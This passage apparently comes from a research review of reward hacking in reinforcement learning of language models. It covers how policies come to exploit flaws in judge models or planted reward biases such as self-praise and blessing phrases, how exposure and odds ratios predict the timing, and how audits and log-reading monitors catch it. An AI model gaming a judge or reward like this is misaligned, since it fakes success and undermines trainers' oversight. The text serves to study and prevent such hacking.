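| Judge | Pattern exploited first | Other planted pattern | Predicted step | Actual step |
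|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.13%, 61%, 3.33 | 0.59%, 90%, 1.35 | 82 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.46%, 69%, 4.33 | 0.66%, 86%, 1.46 | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.40%, 90%, 3.23 | 1.87%, 30%, 1.43 | 84 | 60 |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs. The false-positive rate would have predicted the wrong pattern in four runs, and frequency would have done so in the other two. This is stronger evidence than Wang's blind test, which was inconclusive. But the researchers only trained policies for which one pattern had clearly higher exposure than the others, so the runs don't show how well exposure predicts the first exploited pattern when several have similar exposure. Exploitation also began earlier than predicted in every run, at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step, though within the recorded margin of error.

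### Why hard problems are riskier

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, which it had originally solved in one or two of eight attempts. It did so in none of 12 runs on easy problems, which it had originally solved in five to seven of eight attempts. Even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 never became common in the runs on easy problems.

GRPO explains much of this difference. On hard problems, the three vulnerable main judges accepted only about 20 percent of the answers at first, so an accepted trick was well above its group's average and earned a large advantage. On easy problems they accepted about 65 percent, and the same trick gained much less. Lyu and colleagues account for this with a second score, where q is the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts:

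p · (FPR − q) / √( q(1 − q) )

For the pattern in the example that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time, this gives

hard problems: 0.015 × (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.40 = 0.015

easy problems: 0.015 × (0.60 − 0.65) / 0.48 = −0.002

Training therefore encourages the pattern on hard problems and slightly discourages it on easy ones, where the policy does better by trying to solve the problem. The AUROC of this score was 0.993. The score also explains the one wrong prediction among the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 percent of the time but also accepted 26 percent of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, which may have contributed to the gap.

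Prime Intellect found that its policy learned the secret word fastest when the task was nearly impossible, but also learned it faster on tasks it had already mastered than on moderately difficult ones. The difference from Lyu and colleagues' result probably comes from the reward. Prime Intellect added its bonus to the task score, so using the word still raised the reward once the task was solved. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a correct answer already received the full reward, so a trick could add nothing.

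### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploited pattern better than later ones. In six runs, the policy later exploited a second pattern. Three of these runs had two planted patterns, and in those three the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, even though its initial exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46.

The judge accepted the later pattern more often in every case. Suppose the judge accepts the first pattern 61 percent of the time. Once nearly every answer in a group uses it, the group's average acceptance rate is also about 61 percent, so the pattern no longer gives an answer an advantage. A pattern that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time still gives one, as long as the policy sometimes produces it. In another run with the same two patterns, the policy had stopped producing the more reliable one, and it kept using the first.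 A developer planning a long run should therefore also worry about rare patterns that the judge nearly always accepts.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed the judge instead of the policy. Their test environment, CHERRL, scores answers to open-ended tasks against a rubric and adds a bonus for one irrelevant feature:

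reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if a second judge detects the feature and 0 otherwise. Because the two parts are separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus. They trained Qwen3 4B with bonuses for certain words, a rigid format, blessing phrases or self-praise, on instruction-following and medical tasks.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, between steps 68 and 478. To explain the timing, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and divided the odds of the feature in good answers by its odds in poor answers. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

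| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medicine | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |

The policy tended to discover a bias sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers, probably because rewarding a good answer also reinforces its other features. Exposure doesn't capture this effect because it counts only rewards for wrong answers. The rank correlation in the table is −0.83, but with six runs, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The odds ratio also requires 60 steps of training, so it can serve as an early warning but not as a test before training.

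Hacking seemed to spread faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3 4B produced the rigid format in 66 percent of attempts and the other features in at least 95 percent, and the rigid format spread most slowly. Changing the size of the bonus had little effect on the speed. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the medical policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

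### What the predictions leave out

Lyu and colleagues trained one small policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and six of their seven judges had 7 billion parameters or fewer. The seventh, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a single symbol as an answer on 84.7 percent of problems but almost none of the other patterns. They also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted no pattern more than 1.5 percent of the time, and decided not to train against it. Newer judges may no longer have many of these flaws.

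A list of known patterns also can't reveal new ones. None of the 14 patterns covers the ordinary mathematical mistakes that fooled the judges in Wang's experiments. Fine-tuning also made the planted patterns far more common than normal, so the experiments show that exposure matters but not how often dangerous levels of exposure arise naturally.

The training recipe affects the timing too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied policies that cheat on programming tests. A policy that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach the point where half its answers were cheats than one that cheated less. The order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate all affected when this happened. Lyu and colleagues kept these settings fixed, so the results don't conflict.

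Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few real runs how rewards for one problem change behavior on others. Using ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted when hacking would typically start in a 4-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 11.3 percent across eight recipes. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe had an error of 23.5 percent. Runs with identical settings vary so much that a single trial run is a poor guide to when hacking will start. The simulator needs a detector for each kind of cheating, so it can't predict unknown kinds.

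### An audit before and during training

Together, these studies suggest a sequence of checks:

1. **Rerun the judge.** Use the same prompt and settings as in training, and have the judge assess the same answers several times, as in the consistency rate. Two of Lyu and colleagues' judges gave partly random verdicts, so a single acceptance may be a fluke.
2. **Test the policy's own answers.** Sample the starting policy on the training problems, find the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and group them by what they have in common. Include ordinary mistakes as well as tricks.
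3. **Estimate exposure.** Rank the patterns by exposure, and check whether the judge accepts each one more often than it accepts the average answer. After fixing one flaw, repeat the calculation for the rest.
4. **Bring in an independent judge during training.** Compare its scores with the training judge's at regular checkpoints, as in the two-judge protocol, and use an answer key where one exists. Repeat the exposure estimate on later checkpoints to catch takeovers.

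An agent that reads training logs can help with the last step. Wang, Hao and colleagues built one that saw only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. Its estimate of when hacking began was within 20 steps of the reference on average, while simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six cases. The agent only had to find one planted bias per run, which is easier than telling several natural ones apart.

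### How many samples rule out a rare flaw?

If a flaw appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the rule of three, which says that a flaw absent from n samples has a rate of at most about

3 / n

with 95 percent confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives exact sample sizes for rates of 1 and 0.1 percent. The last two columns show what those rates mean for a run like Lyu and colleagues', with 256 answers per step for 300 steps.

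| Rate to rule out | Clean samples needed | Exposure if the judge always accepts | Expected appearances in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2.6 | 768 |
| 0.1% | about 2,995 | 0.26 | 77 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 0.026 | 8 |

A pattern's absence from Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples puts an upper limit of 0.075 percent on its rate and 0.19 on its exposure, well below the level at which the policy exploited anything in their main runs. But the samples came from only 250 problems, with 16 from each. If a flaw appears only on certain problems, repeatedly sampling the others won't reveal it. In the worst case, the 4,000 samples are only as informative as 250, and the limit on the rate rises to 1.2 percent.

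One way to study rarer flaws is to steer the policy toward them and then correct for how unlikely it was to go that way on its own. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* started a model's reasoning with text that led toward cheating on programming problems. Early in training, this method underestimated the true rate of cheating by a factor of roughly 300 to 100,000, because most early cheats came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce cheating code. But the trend in the estimates predicted which kinds of cheating would emerge. The test mainly compared a model fine-tuned on cheating with models that weren't, though, and it didn't involve reinforcement learning.
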